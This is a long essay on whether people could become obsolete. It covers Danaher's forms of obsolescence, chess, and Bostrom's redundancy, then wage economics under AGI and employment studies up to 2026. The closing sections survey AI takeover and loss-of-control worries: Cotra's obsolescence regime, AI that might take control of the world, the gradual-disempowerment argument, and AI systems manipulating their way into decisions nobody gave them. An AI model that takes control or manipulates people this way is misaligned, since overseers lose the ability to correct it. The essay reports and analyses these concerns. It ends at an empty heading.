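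Danaher thinks that losing to a machine should hurt less than losing to a person. He compares a factory that closes because nobody wants its product with one that dismisses half its workers for poor performance. Both are disasters for those who lose their jobs, but in the closed factory nobody has failed, and the workers have some reason to stand together. That seems right about the closed factory, but automation often works more like the second one, because a displaced worker may still be competing with other people, some of whom were luckier. When telephone exchanges switched to dialling, older operators ended up worse off while women a few years younger became typists, and somebody who owns shares in the machines may do better than either.

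In his commentary, Danaher also questions why falling behind should make people value their lives less. It would do so only in a society that values people mainly for what they produce. He thinks most rich countries are somewhere between that view and Kant's, and that machines could push them either way. A country where hardly anybody was productive might hold nearly everybody in contempt, or it might stop using productivity to decide who mattered. Sparrow assumes something like the first outcome and Danaher hopes for the second, but neither has much evidence about which is more likely.

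### Danaher's four forms

In his longer article, Danaher distinguishes actual obsolescence, where a person's abilities fall short of the standard, from perceived obsolescence, where the person or others think they do. He also distinguishes narrow obsolescence, which affects a few activities, from general obsolescence, which affects a broad range, conceivably all known activities. He treats these as matters of degree. The table gives his verdicts on the four combinations, with examples.

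| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Plausible, and has happened: people who calculated for a living | Plausible, and has happened: a capable older worker whom an employer writes off |
| **General** | Uncertain: somebody who falls short for every purpose | Plausible and coherent: a retired man whose family thinks he has nothing left to offer |

The belief that a skill is useless can become true because people hold it. If everybody believes it, nobody teaches the skill, and thirty years later nobody can practise it well enough to compete. Danaher's example of driving shows how facts and attitudes might combine. If self-driving cars turned out to be safer and cheaper, human drivers would fall short of the new standard. People might then come to see driving oneself as a selfish luxury, or even as like drink-driving, and a careful driver on an empty road would face the same disapproval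 as a reckless one.

He thinks perceived general obsolescence is a real danger. People may still have plenty to do but be unable to see it, or others may encourage them not to see it, as when Western societies assume that the old are only a burden. He suspects this is mostly what Sparrow has in mind. If so, the remedy is more to change what a society admires than to stop the technology.

Danaher's case against actual general obsolescence has two main premises. First, a person would be obsolete in general only if they fell short for every purpose that people can serve. People are adaptable and keep inventing new activities, so these purposes have no obvious end, or are at least too many for anybody to exhaust. Second, people value some activities, including games and friendships, for the doing rather than the result, so a machine that gets the result more efficiently does not take away the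 reason for doing them. Danaher concludes that a person who has lost every job to machines will still have something left to do.

The premise about the endless list gives the argument little support. People could keep inventing purposes forever and machines could still serve every one of them better, just as the list of even numbers is endless but contains no odd ones. An adaptable worker is safe only if machines are less adaptable, and that is a fact about today's machines rather than about human nature. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the other premise, that for some activities it doesn't matter whether a machine is better.

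The most extreme of Danaher's own three reservations is that an accident or illness can destroy nearly all of somebody's abilities, as in a persistent vegetative state, though he notes that such cases are rare and that technology does not cause them. His willingness to call such a patient generally obsolete "for all intents and purposes" shows why Kant's followers resist the word. It judges a person by how efficiently he serves as a means to something, which is not why a wife visits her husband in that state every day.

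He is also unsure whether society would adapt. New purposes might be available in principle, but people in an economy built around work may lack the money, training or encouragement to take them up. Marxists call people whom the economy has no use for a "surplus population". This is a serious problem, but it would be clearer to say that the economy doesn't need their labour, since people with small children, for example, still have children who depend on them.

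Danaher still worries that people can lose their place in a game or hobby to other people. A club tennis player does not mind that a machine can serve faster, but may give up if every opponent is now thirty years younger. Danaher reports a similar point from Sparrow, that solving a sudoku puzzle is less satisfying when others can do it in half the time. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, thought that people nearly always base their self-esteem on such comparisons. If he was right, leisure offers less protection than Danaher hopes, although the threat still comes from other people rather than machines.

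These reservations explain why Danaher marks actual general obsolescence as "uncertain" in his table. His abstract makes the much stronger claim that it is "not a coherent concept". An incoherent concept, such as a married bachelor, cannot apply to anybody, yet Danaher thinks this one might apply to the patient he describes. His arguments fit the table better. We can coherently imagine somebody who is no use to anyone for anything, including keeping a friend company, but there is little reason to think that better machines would produce such a person.

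### What chess settles

Danaher writes that people are, strictly speaking, "actually obsolete when it comes to chess playing", because machines have long been better at it. On the next page he writes that the idea of obsolescence "simply makes no sense" when applied to such activities. These statements conflict, but both can be nearly right if they refer to different purposes.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, and ordinary chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. If the purpose is to find the best move in a position, people are obsolete. Commentators and grandmasters preparing for a match check their opinions against a program. Tournaments used to adjourn long games overnight, while the players and their assistants searched for the right continuation. Organizers gave up adjournments in the 1990s, largely because computers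 could do the searching.

People who play usually want to find good moves themselves, against someone else who is trying to do the same. A program cannot do that for them, any more than a forklift can do someone's weightlifting. A player who secretly consults a program is cheating under tournament rules, whereas an engineer who secretly used a calculator instead of a slide rule would have been making a sensible choice. So people are obsolete as a way of finding the best move, but not as players.

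This gives a test for other activities, which is whether the people involved would be satisfied to get the result without doing the activity. A traveller who wants to be in Leeds by noon would be, but a hiker who wants to walk there would not. Many activities, such as phoning a friend, are mixed. Somebody who phones on a dull evening may only want conversation, which a chatbot can supply. But somebody who phones Maria to find out how her operation went wants to hear from her, so even a wittier and more patient chatbot would be no use.

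In most paid work, unlike in chess, customers mainly want the result. No patient would choose the less reliable of two surgeons just because that surgeon would enjoy the work. Chess shows that people can keep doing some activities after machines become much better at them, but we can infer little from it about how many people could earn a living from such activities, or whether an activity that nobody else depends on is enough to live for.

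### When nobody needs the work

Suppose machines do all the paid work and everyone still has enough to live on. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two ways people might then be redundant. Shallow redundancy means nobody needs human labour any more. People lose their jobs but still have reasons to put effort into keeping fit, learning a language, furnishing a house or bringing up children. Retired people with good pensions already live somewhat like this.

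Deep redundancy removes many of those reasons as well, because it means that I do not need my own work, whereas shallow redundancy means only that other people do not need it. If a pill produced the same fitness as an hour's running, nobody would need to run to stay healthy. A program that knew somebody's taste well enough could choose better furniture than they would find in a month of looking. Nobody would need to study a language to speak it if a device could put the language straight into the brain.

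Most of these technologies do not exist and some may never exist, but the idea shows how much of leisure is really unpaid work. People who run only to lower their blood pressure would presumably take the pill, while those who like running would lose nothing. Bostrom thinks people could also set themselves goals that only their own effort would meet, as golfers do when they aim to get the ball into the hole using only a club. Traditions and personal ties would give them other things to do. For example, a grandson would still have a reason to go to his grandmother's birthday, because she wants him in particular to be there.

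Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, makes a similar distinction, but between work and life in general. He writes that "Human obsolescence is imminent", and he welcomes it at work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time. But he considers the automation of life in general a threat, since machines might leave people with nothing to achieve, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of what the machines provide. He considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep up, which he finds risky and perhaps not very attractive, or they could devote themselves to "virtual" worlds whose goals are more like those of games.

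In the later article, Danaher goes further and gives two reasons for welcoming even broad obsolescence. One is that it frees people from others' demands, which are not always good. He imagines a fit young man in Nazi Germany, under enormous pressure to fight for the regime, and an older or weaker man whom nobody expects to be of any use. The second man has a better chance of living decently.

This depends on the regime leaving him alone, as Danaher says. The Nazis murdered hundreds of thousands of disabled and mentally ill people, whom their propaganda described as useless mouths to feed. So the example is more a warning than a comfort, because being useless to a bad government helps only people it cannot or does not want to harm.

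Danaher also gives a gentler example. The eighteenth-century French writer Madame de Lambert said that old age "liberates us from the tyranny of opinion", in her case from the demand that women please men. Danaher thinks many people would feel similar relief if nobody expected them to be employable. At present they must acquire qualifications they don't want and show devotion to jobs they dislike, and they are penalized if they refuse. He adds that even reasonable demands limit freedom, because people have not chosen them. This is persuasive for a retired clerk with a pension, but less so for a clerk who loses her job at fifty with no savings, because she no longer has to please a manager but still has to pay rent.

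Danaher's other reason is that a society could prepare for automation by building what he calls a culture of obsolescence. Its members would not expect one another to be useful, and would give games, relationships and pleasure the prestige that careers have now. He assumes that automation can bring great benefits and that its major drawback is making people obsolete. He argues that obsolescence is a major drawback only where people regard it as a tragedy, so if they stopped seeing it that way, they could have the benefits without the grief.

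But people who are not needed may also lose their bargaining power. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. A change of culture cannot make up for losing that power, and people who had learned not to mind being unnecessary might not notice if their government stopped listening. Danaher admits that his plan faces the same difficulty as Sparrow's regulations, since firms and governments automate to stay ahead of rivals and may not wait for the culture to change.

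### Albert and the wish to contribute

Danaher tests his view on an imaginary man called Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens. Albert trains for twenty years, and just as he finishes, somebody builds a robot that operates far better than he ever will. Nobody forced this standard on him, so it is hard to see how the robot has set him free. Danaher agrees that this is bad for Albert, but he doubts that the ambition was entirely Albert's own, since Albert chose from the careers that his society offered and grew up believing that a career is the main route to happiness. In a different culture he might have wanted something else.

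That is a better answer for a child born today than for Albert, who, like the experienced switchboard operators, has spent twenty years on a skill that is no longer needed. It also leaves out what he wanted from surgery. If he only wanted patients to recover, he should be delighted with the robot, and if he loved the delicate handwork, he could keep practising it on models, as chess players go on playing. But most likely he wanted to be the person who made sick people well, and neither of these would give him that.

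Many people, like Albert, want to contribute something, not just be pleasantly occupied. Danaher answers this objection with the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that every practice has its own internal goods. A chess player can learn to be decisive and gracious in defeat, and there are ways of being a good baker or ballet dancer that make sense only within baking or ballet. People who pursue such activities together can achieve mastery and form close ties, even if nothing they do affects the outside world. MacIntyre also requires that an activity fit into the story of a person's life and the values of their community, so Danaher thinks the culture would have to change first.

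This shows that a life without contribution need not be empty, but such a life could still lack something. A woman might spend her evenings knitting hats for premature babies, then learn that the hospital has been throwing the hats away because it has better ones. Even if she enjoyed the knitting, got better at it and made friends in the knitting group, and so had all the internal goods, she would still feel cheated. Telling her that her culture had taught her to care about babies would not help much.

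She could contribute in other ways, because a contribution does not have to be the best or cheapest available. If her niece wants a hat that her aunt made, no factory can supply it. A chess player gives an opponent a game, and a friend who listens to bad news does some good even if a machine would have listened more skilfully. Very capable machines might take away the chance to help strangers, who want their operation to succeed and do not mind who performs it. Albert could still matter a great deal to his family, but he could not save a stranger's life, which was probably what he had in mind at thirteen.

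## Whether human labour could lose its value

Albert needs an income as well as a purpose. If a robot replaces him as a surgeon, he can look for other work. But if machines do every job for less than it costs to keep him alive, his labour is economically obsolete. Something like this happened to horses. Around 1915, the United States had some 26 million horses and mules, which pulled most of its ploughs and carts. By 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over this work, it had about 3 million.

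In the early 1980s, the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses and expected the human role in production to shrink in the same way. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, uses the comparison in *What would "peak human" look like?* to challenge a common argument that machines cannot cause lasting unemployment. According to that argument, machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, and the new spending creates work for anyone who lost a job. DeLong replies that the same reasoning would have shown a century ago that horses would always find enough work to pay for their feed. Horses were as strong in 1950 as in 1910, but by 1950 an extra horse was usually worth less to its owner than its feed and care cost.

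People did better than horses because every machine needed somebody to control it. Power looms and steam engines replaced manual work, but they couldn't control themselves, and nothing could compete with a human brain at that task. Wages rose along with the use of machinery. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), puts the median American's income in 2022 about 50 percent above its 1974 level, after inflation. DeLong fears that people will lose this protection once machines can also do the controlling.

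Unlike horses, people can own property, buy things and live on savings, rents or pensions, and their employers do not decide how many children they have. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, made a similar argument against the comparison in 2015 and added that people can vote. These differences affect what happens to people after their labour loses its value, but they do not stop it from losing its value. Firms need customers but do not have to hire them, and pensioners, for example, buy a great deal from companies that will never employ them.

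### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on wages

Economists who expect people to keep their jobs usually appeal to comparative advantage, an idea from international trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for anyone else. Even a producer who is worse at making everything can have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose a person can make one unit of A or one unit of B in an hour, while a machine can make 100 of A or 20 of B.

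| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Machine** | 100 | 20 | 5 |

The machine is better at making both goods, but its lead is smaller in B. If machine hours are scarce and customers want both goods, each B that the person makes saves the machine three minutes, enough to make five units of A. The machine's owner would therefore trade up to five units of A for it. The person could have made only one A in that hour, so both gain if the person makes B and trades it for A.

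Now suppose that anybody can rent as many machines as they like for $2 an hour. A machine-made unit of A then costs 2 cents and a unit of B costs 10 cents. Nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents for a B, so an hour's work earns at most 10 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in B and still has a job, but the wage may be too low to cover food.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a machine costs c dollars an hour and makes m units, each unit costs c/m. A person who makes h units an hour for a wage of w costs w/h per unit. An employer who only wants the product will hire the person only if w/h is no more than c/m, so:

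wage ≤ machine's hourly cost × (human output ÷ machine output)

The wage ceiling is $2 × 1/20, or 10 cents, for B and $2 × 1/100, or 2 cents, for A. People do best at the tasks where machines' advantage is smallest, as comparative advantage implies. The ceiling applies only if machines can do the task, enough of them are available at $2, and buyers do not care who does the work. Wages can also fall below the ceiling, for example if too many people make B.

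*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Matthew Barnett (2025) for the research group Epoch AI, makes the same objection to relying on comparative advantage. Critics often accuse pessimists of the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed number of jobs. Barnett accepts that the number isn't fixed and that someone willing to work for almost nothing can always find something to do, but he worries that the work might not pay enough to buy food.

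### Whether cheaper goods make up for lower pay

Ten cents an hour is a very low wage, but machines have also lowered prices. Ten cents now buys one B or five of A, whereas before the machines came an hour's work produced only one of either. If people needed only A and B, the worker would be better off than before.

But people also need things that machines cannot multiply so easily. Suppose the land on which somebody sleeps and grows food costs $5 a day. Ten hours' work at 10 cents an hour brings in only $1. More machines make A and B cheaper still, but they do not make more land, and the machines' owners may want the same land for solar panels and data centres. If machines were so scarce that an hour of their time cost $200, the ceiling on the wage for making B would be $10 an hour, and ten hours' work would bring in $100, twenty times the cost of the land. So whether a wage covers what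 people need depends on how the price of machine time compares with the price of land, energy and anything else that both people and machines use.

Cheap food alone may not be enough to sustain a population. Smith points out that the horse population collapsed even as calories were becoming cheaper, because the city land used for stables and the human time spent looking after the animals had come to earn more in other uses.

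Barnett analyses the problem with a production function, an equation that relates an economy's output to what goes into it. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the goods above, it is:

output = T × L^x × K^y × N^z

T is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and N is land. The exponents x, y and z add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. The wage is the output that one more worker adds. Barnett uses "AGI" for technology that can replace workers at every task, including physical ones, a stricter definition than usual. Each such machine therefore counts as additional labour.

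If labour and capital both double while land stays the same, this equation multiplies wages by 2^(−z). If the land exponent z is 0.1, each doubling cuts wages by about 7 percent, and ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, halve them. Technology would have to become twice as productive over the same period to keep wages level. If factories and roads grew more slowly than the machine workforce, wages would fall faster. Barnett thinks this could happen because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But he admits that AGI would also help to build railways and invent better technology.

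Barnett therefore finds it plausible that wages will rise for years after AGI arrives, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. Before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved too slowly to keep up with population growth, and most people lived close to subsistence. He expects similar conditions to return eventually, because technology cannot improve forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. If machines needed less energy than a human body, wages could stay below subsistence.

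Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance that they will before 2125. His argument supports the claim that wages will fall better than it supports these dates. Even if technology must stop improving within 30,000 years, that is little evidence about 2125, unless machines do research so quickly that technology nears its limits within a century, or land runs short long before technology stops improving. Both are possible, but his equations don't estimate when either would happen.

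### How scarce computing power would have to be

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but he thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. He argues that this would require something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. The obvious candidate is computing power, since human brains and muscles do not need chips.

In his example, a certain amount of computing could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 an hour, but using the AI as a doctor would forgo the extra $1,000 it could produce in engineering. The AI therefore does the engineering and the human sees the patient. The wage ceiling leads to the same result. An hour of machine time costs $2,000, because it can earn that much in engineering, and the human doctor is a fifth as productive as the AI doctor, so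 her ceiling is $400. Her work is worth only $200 an hour to the patient, so the machine does not undercut her.

However, anyone who can earn $2,000 from an hour of computing will want to build more computers. The extra computers will go to less valuable engineering projects, and eventually to medicine. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society spends more, which keeps raising what AI could earn in its best use. But if computing is plentiful enough to reach less valuable uses too, its price depends on the least valuable use that still gets some, not on the best one. A richer society might want so much more of everything that this price stays high, but wealth alone does not guarantee it.

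Smith also cites Rock's law, that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have barely changed, so he infers that something other than energy must make computing power hard to expand. But a factory that costs twice as much can produce far more than twice the computing power. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as it did in the decades Moravec studied, the ceiling will come down.

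Land and electricity are a different kind of limit because people need them too. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* counts them among the things that will keep computing scarce compared with human labour. Their scarcity would make machine time more expensive, but it would also raise the cost of workers' food and heating. Smith recognises this, and mentions the cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late nineteenth century, when the market directed local resources to richer buyers far away. In his 2026 introduction, he writes that the real economic danger of AI is that it will use up land and energy, and he favours some legal limit on how much data centres can take.

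Smith and Barnett therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that people will have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that it would not earn them enough to buy food if demand from machines priced them out of land and energy. Smith expects chips to run short before land and energy do, and thinks most governments would intervene before people starved. Barnett expects competition for land and energy to determine the outcome in the long run. Whether governments would intervene depends on how much political influence people would have without valuable labour.

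### Wages that rise until the last task

Automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. Suppose building a shed takes ten steps of an hour each, and the shed sells for $200. One person working alone earns $20 an hour. If machines do nine of the steps for almost nothing, the same person can finish a shed every hour and earn up to $200 an hour, until the greater supply of sheds lowers the price. Bessen's weavers were in this situation. But once a machine can do the last step for $2, the builder can earn no more than $2 for it.

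The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh applied this idea to a whole economy in 2024. As Smith summarizes their model, human labour complements machines until very near the end of automation, then suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them. Workers lose the high pay they could get for skills machines lacked, but their wages do not fall to zero. If a few tasks always require people, wages can instead grow without limit. The model does not give a single forecast, because scarce land and energy push wages down and new inventions push them up.

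In a talk summarized in *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek says wages will probably rise until automation reaches some threshold, then suddenly collapse. He adds that no economic law makes technology create jobs. He thinks it has done so in the past because human labour was the scarce input. This explains the historical record better than the idea that new jobs simply turn up, and it gives a reason why technology might stop creating jobs.

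### A higher wage but a vanishing share

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, reaches a gentler conclusion about wages from similar assumptions in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, and that computing power will grow without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

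Restrepo argues that machines will end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If machines did half of the essential tasks and people did the rest, output in the machines' half could keep growing while output in the people's half stood still. An additional computer would soon be worth more in the people's half, so its owner would use it there. Restrepo says some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because so many people would already be doing it for such low pay that using computers would not be worthwhile.

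Pay in his model follows the ceiling derived above. If it takes 1,000 units of computing to replicate an hour of a surgeon's work, and each unit adds 10 cents to output, the surgeon earns $100 an hour. Workers choose the tasks that take the most computing to replicate. Restrepo cites estimates that put a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. If a chip that does 10^15 operations a second rents for about $2 an hour, and replacing a worker takes as much computing as the brain does, the ceiling would be between $2 and $2,000 an hour. That range is too wide to be of much use for prediction, but both figures fall if computing becomes cheaper.

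Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below what they were before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. A competitive market already maximizes output, so moving them could not increase the total. Their work in the AGI economy must therefore be worth at least as much as what they would produce in the zone. The same is true of the person making B, whose hour of work is still worth at least one unit of B.

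Labour's share of income can fall even if wages rise. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it in wages, and after AGI it produces $1 million and pays $90. Wages would have risen by half, but labour's share would have dropped from 60 percent to 0.009 percent, and nearly all the rest would go to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo expects the share to approach zero because the number of people limits human labour, while computing power could grow from about 10^21 operations a second today to as many as 10^54.

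He also considers machines that do scientific research. His equation for output then implies an outcome closer to Smith's hopes than to Barnett's fears, in which wages keep rising as technology improves, although output rises faster and labour's share continues to fall.

The guarantee covers only total wages, so some workers can lose heavily while others gain. If the main obstacle to automation is finding the right software, Restrepo expects sudden drops in pay when software can do the last task that required a particular skill. If the obstacle is a shortage of computers, the change is gradual and workers have longer to move to other work.

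Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee also fails if production needs land or another scarce resource, because the people in the AI-free zone would have to compete for it. He thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. If it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and income from such resources would still rise, so people as a group would not be worse off, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But that sum includes landowners' gains, and a tenant might lose more in rent than she gained in any other way.

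Restrepo concludes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". He also writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in the AGI economy "we would not be missed". These statements are consistent because an employer may still pay someone $100 an hour to save $100 worth of computing, even though the economy would grow almost as fast without that person's work.

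Low wages need not mean poverty either. In *Life after work*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while living standards rise sharply, because people also have income from other sources. In an article of his own, Barnett lists investments, government welfare and charity as such sources, and warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Human labour could therefore become economically obsolete in a country where everybody lived well, although anybody without property would depend on the decisions of others.

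### Work that buyers want a person to do

The wage ceiling assumes that buyers care only about the product. If a couple wants a human singer at their wedding, a machine that sings for 10 cents an hour doesn't limit what they will pay her. Economists call such work relational, which roughly means that part of its value comes from who does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses the "relational sector" as its first candidate for what would still be in short supply.

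Restrepo doubts that it is a complete exception. He asks readers to imagine a therapist program that works as well as the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. His argument is convincing for the sick child, because the parents want a cure. It is less convincing for a restaurant where the regulars come to see the owner, and it hardly applies to professional tennis, where the audience pays to watch people.

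A small sector could still support many people if the economy became large enough. Suppose 60 percent of all income now goes to human labour, and machines make the economy a hundred times larger. If people then spent only 1 percent of their income on work they wanted a person to do, total wages would be two thirds higher than before. If they spent 0.1 percent, total wages would fall by five sixths. Total wages would therefore depend on whether people keep spending a steady share of their income on human work as they become richer. Smith expects that people in a very rich society would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

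Demand for human workers may be weaker than it seems, because much of what looks like a wish for human company is a wish for the result of the work. Wealthy households in the nineteenth century kept maids to clean the grates and wash the linen, and their descendants bought central heating and washing machines. Some people also prefer human workers because they distrust machines, but that distrust can fade, as it did among passengers who once insisted on an elevator operator. Barnett expects people to be slow to trust AI with management and government, but only until it has proved reliable.

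The money might also reach few workers. A famous singer can sell recordings to millions, so heavy spending on human music could support very few musicians. Spending on nursing, coaching and hairdressing reaches more workers because each hour of work serves only one person or a few. If a handful of people owned most of the computers, demand for human work would also depend largely on their tastes, and one owner with the income of a million people could not attend as many concerts as a million people could.

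Smith, Barnett and Restrepo do not estimate how large this sector could be. It probably would not disappear, since sport and live performance have survived cheap recordings, but their survival does not show that the sector could employ most adults. If hundreds of millions of people looked for relational work at once, competition among them could lower pay even if no machine could do the work.

### The employment evidence up to November 2026

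The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap had been 15 percent.

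More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew about 6 percent. The gap among young workers came mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with those tasks. Firms adjusted employment rather than basic pay, so the study does not show the fall in wages that Barnett expects.

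Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects remote work, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that their gap persists after they control for remote work, so remote work probably does not explain all of it.

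Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. New graduates enter the labour market in these months, and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The 2026 rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

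The two American studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and goes into sales instead is not working in an exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. Similarly, young women who could not become telephone operators became typists. Official surveys are also too small to measure changes in narrow groups precisely, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest effect.

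European evidence is just as mixed. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) found that employment fell among young people in exposed occupations but was stable overall. According to figures in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in these occupations fell by 14 percent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment grew by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed. Longer education and a changing population could explain part of the fall among the young. In France, *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total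 employment.

Infobae also reports that Eurofound, a European Union agency, found no disproportionate harm to young people across the 27 member countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent among young people and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent among those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger relative drop for the older group. The share of newly hired young people who went into occupations with heavy AI use rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025.

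In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI than in jobs more vulnerable to replacement, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 dropped from 4 to 3.3 percent in low-exposure jobs and from 3.2 to 3 percent in the more vulnerable ones. Hiring in coding jobs also fell, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people.

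Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations, especially in the United States. They do not show that human labour in general is losing its value. Even if AI caused the whole American gap, total wages could still rise, as they do in Restrepo's model, although some groups of workers lose. Young people may also find other jobs that pay just as well.

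But steady employment is not good evidence that labour will keep its value either. Korinek expects wages to rise until automation passes a threshold, so we would expect a healthy labour market in 2026 whether or not a collapse comes later. The number of working horses in America kept growing after the first motor cars appeared. The workers in these studies, like the telephone operators, could still look for jobs that machines did badly.

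## Whether people would still be needed to make decisions

In many warehouses, a program decides which shelf each worker walks to next. The workers have jobs but decide very little, so steady employment would not prove that people were still in charge, and falling wages would not prove the opposite.

People are unnecessary as decision-makers when any firm, army or government that relies on human judgement loses to those that rely on AI. Organisations then no longer need people to win customers, wars or whatever else they compete for. This is a demanding definition. A program that spots bad loans better than any loan officer makes one kind of human judgement unnecessary, but the bank may still need people to decide whether to lend to farmers at all. Human directors become unnecessary only when banks that have them generally do worse than banks without them.

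### The obsolescence regime

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, uses the term "obsolescence regime" for a world in which anyone who wanted something done would rather ask an AI than a person, because the AI would be cheaper, faster and more capable. In that world, a company with only human managers would go out of business, and a country with only human generals would lose its wars. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper started the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, and in its first post, *What we're doing here*, Cotra set out to think ahead to a future "in which AI is making all the most important decisions".

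People could lose control of decisions without anyone seizing power. A manager might follow an AI's advice because it is usually right, then stop reading the reasons because they are long, and keep her title throughout. But she would then depend on the AI to act in her interests. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes Cotra's comparison of people in this position to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child could not tell honest candidates from dishonest ones, because both would interview well.

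In the blog post *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper said the most important step was to pause before training a model "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely".

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a different milestone, AI that could keep itself going if every human died. She added that AI systems might take control of the world well before that, while they still depended on people for important physical tasks.

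### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Cotra's professional interest is in AI systems that might take over. A different group of researchers thinks people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it to. Their argument appears in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the conference version of a longer paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has four steps:

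1. AI comes to do the work of institutions, including their decision-making, better than people do.
2. Competition punishes organisations that keep people in the loop.
3. Firms and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.
4. Once they no longer need people, people may lose their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. If most income came from AI, its owners could pay for more lobbying and media. That would change what voters wanted and which laws passed, and the new laws might favour AI further. They think the result could be irreversible, so they count it as an existential risk even if nobody is killed.

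David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, made the argument in a 2025 essay for *The Guardian*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he warned that while AI companies work to prevent machines from going rogue, a quieter danger is that AI will outcompete people in every part of society.

AI Impacts quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who raised this worry in 2014. He wrote that people would find it harder to control a world in which machines handled management, investment and the design of new machines. AI Impacts' own version of the argument adds the premise that AI systems would also manipulate their way into decisions nobody had given them. Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on that premise, so evidence that AI systems are obedient would not answer their argument.

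### Whether AI makes better decisions

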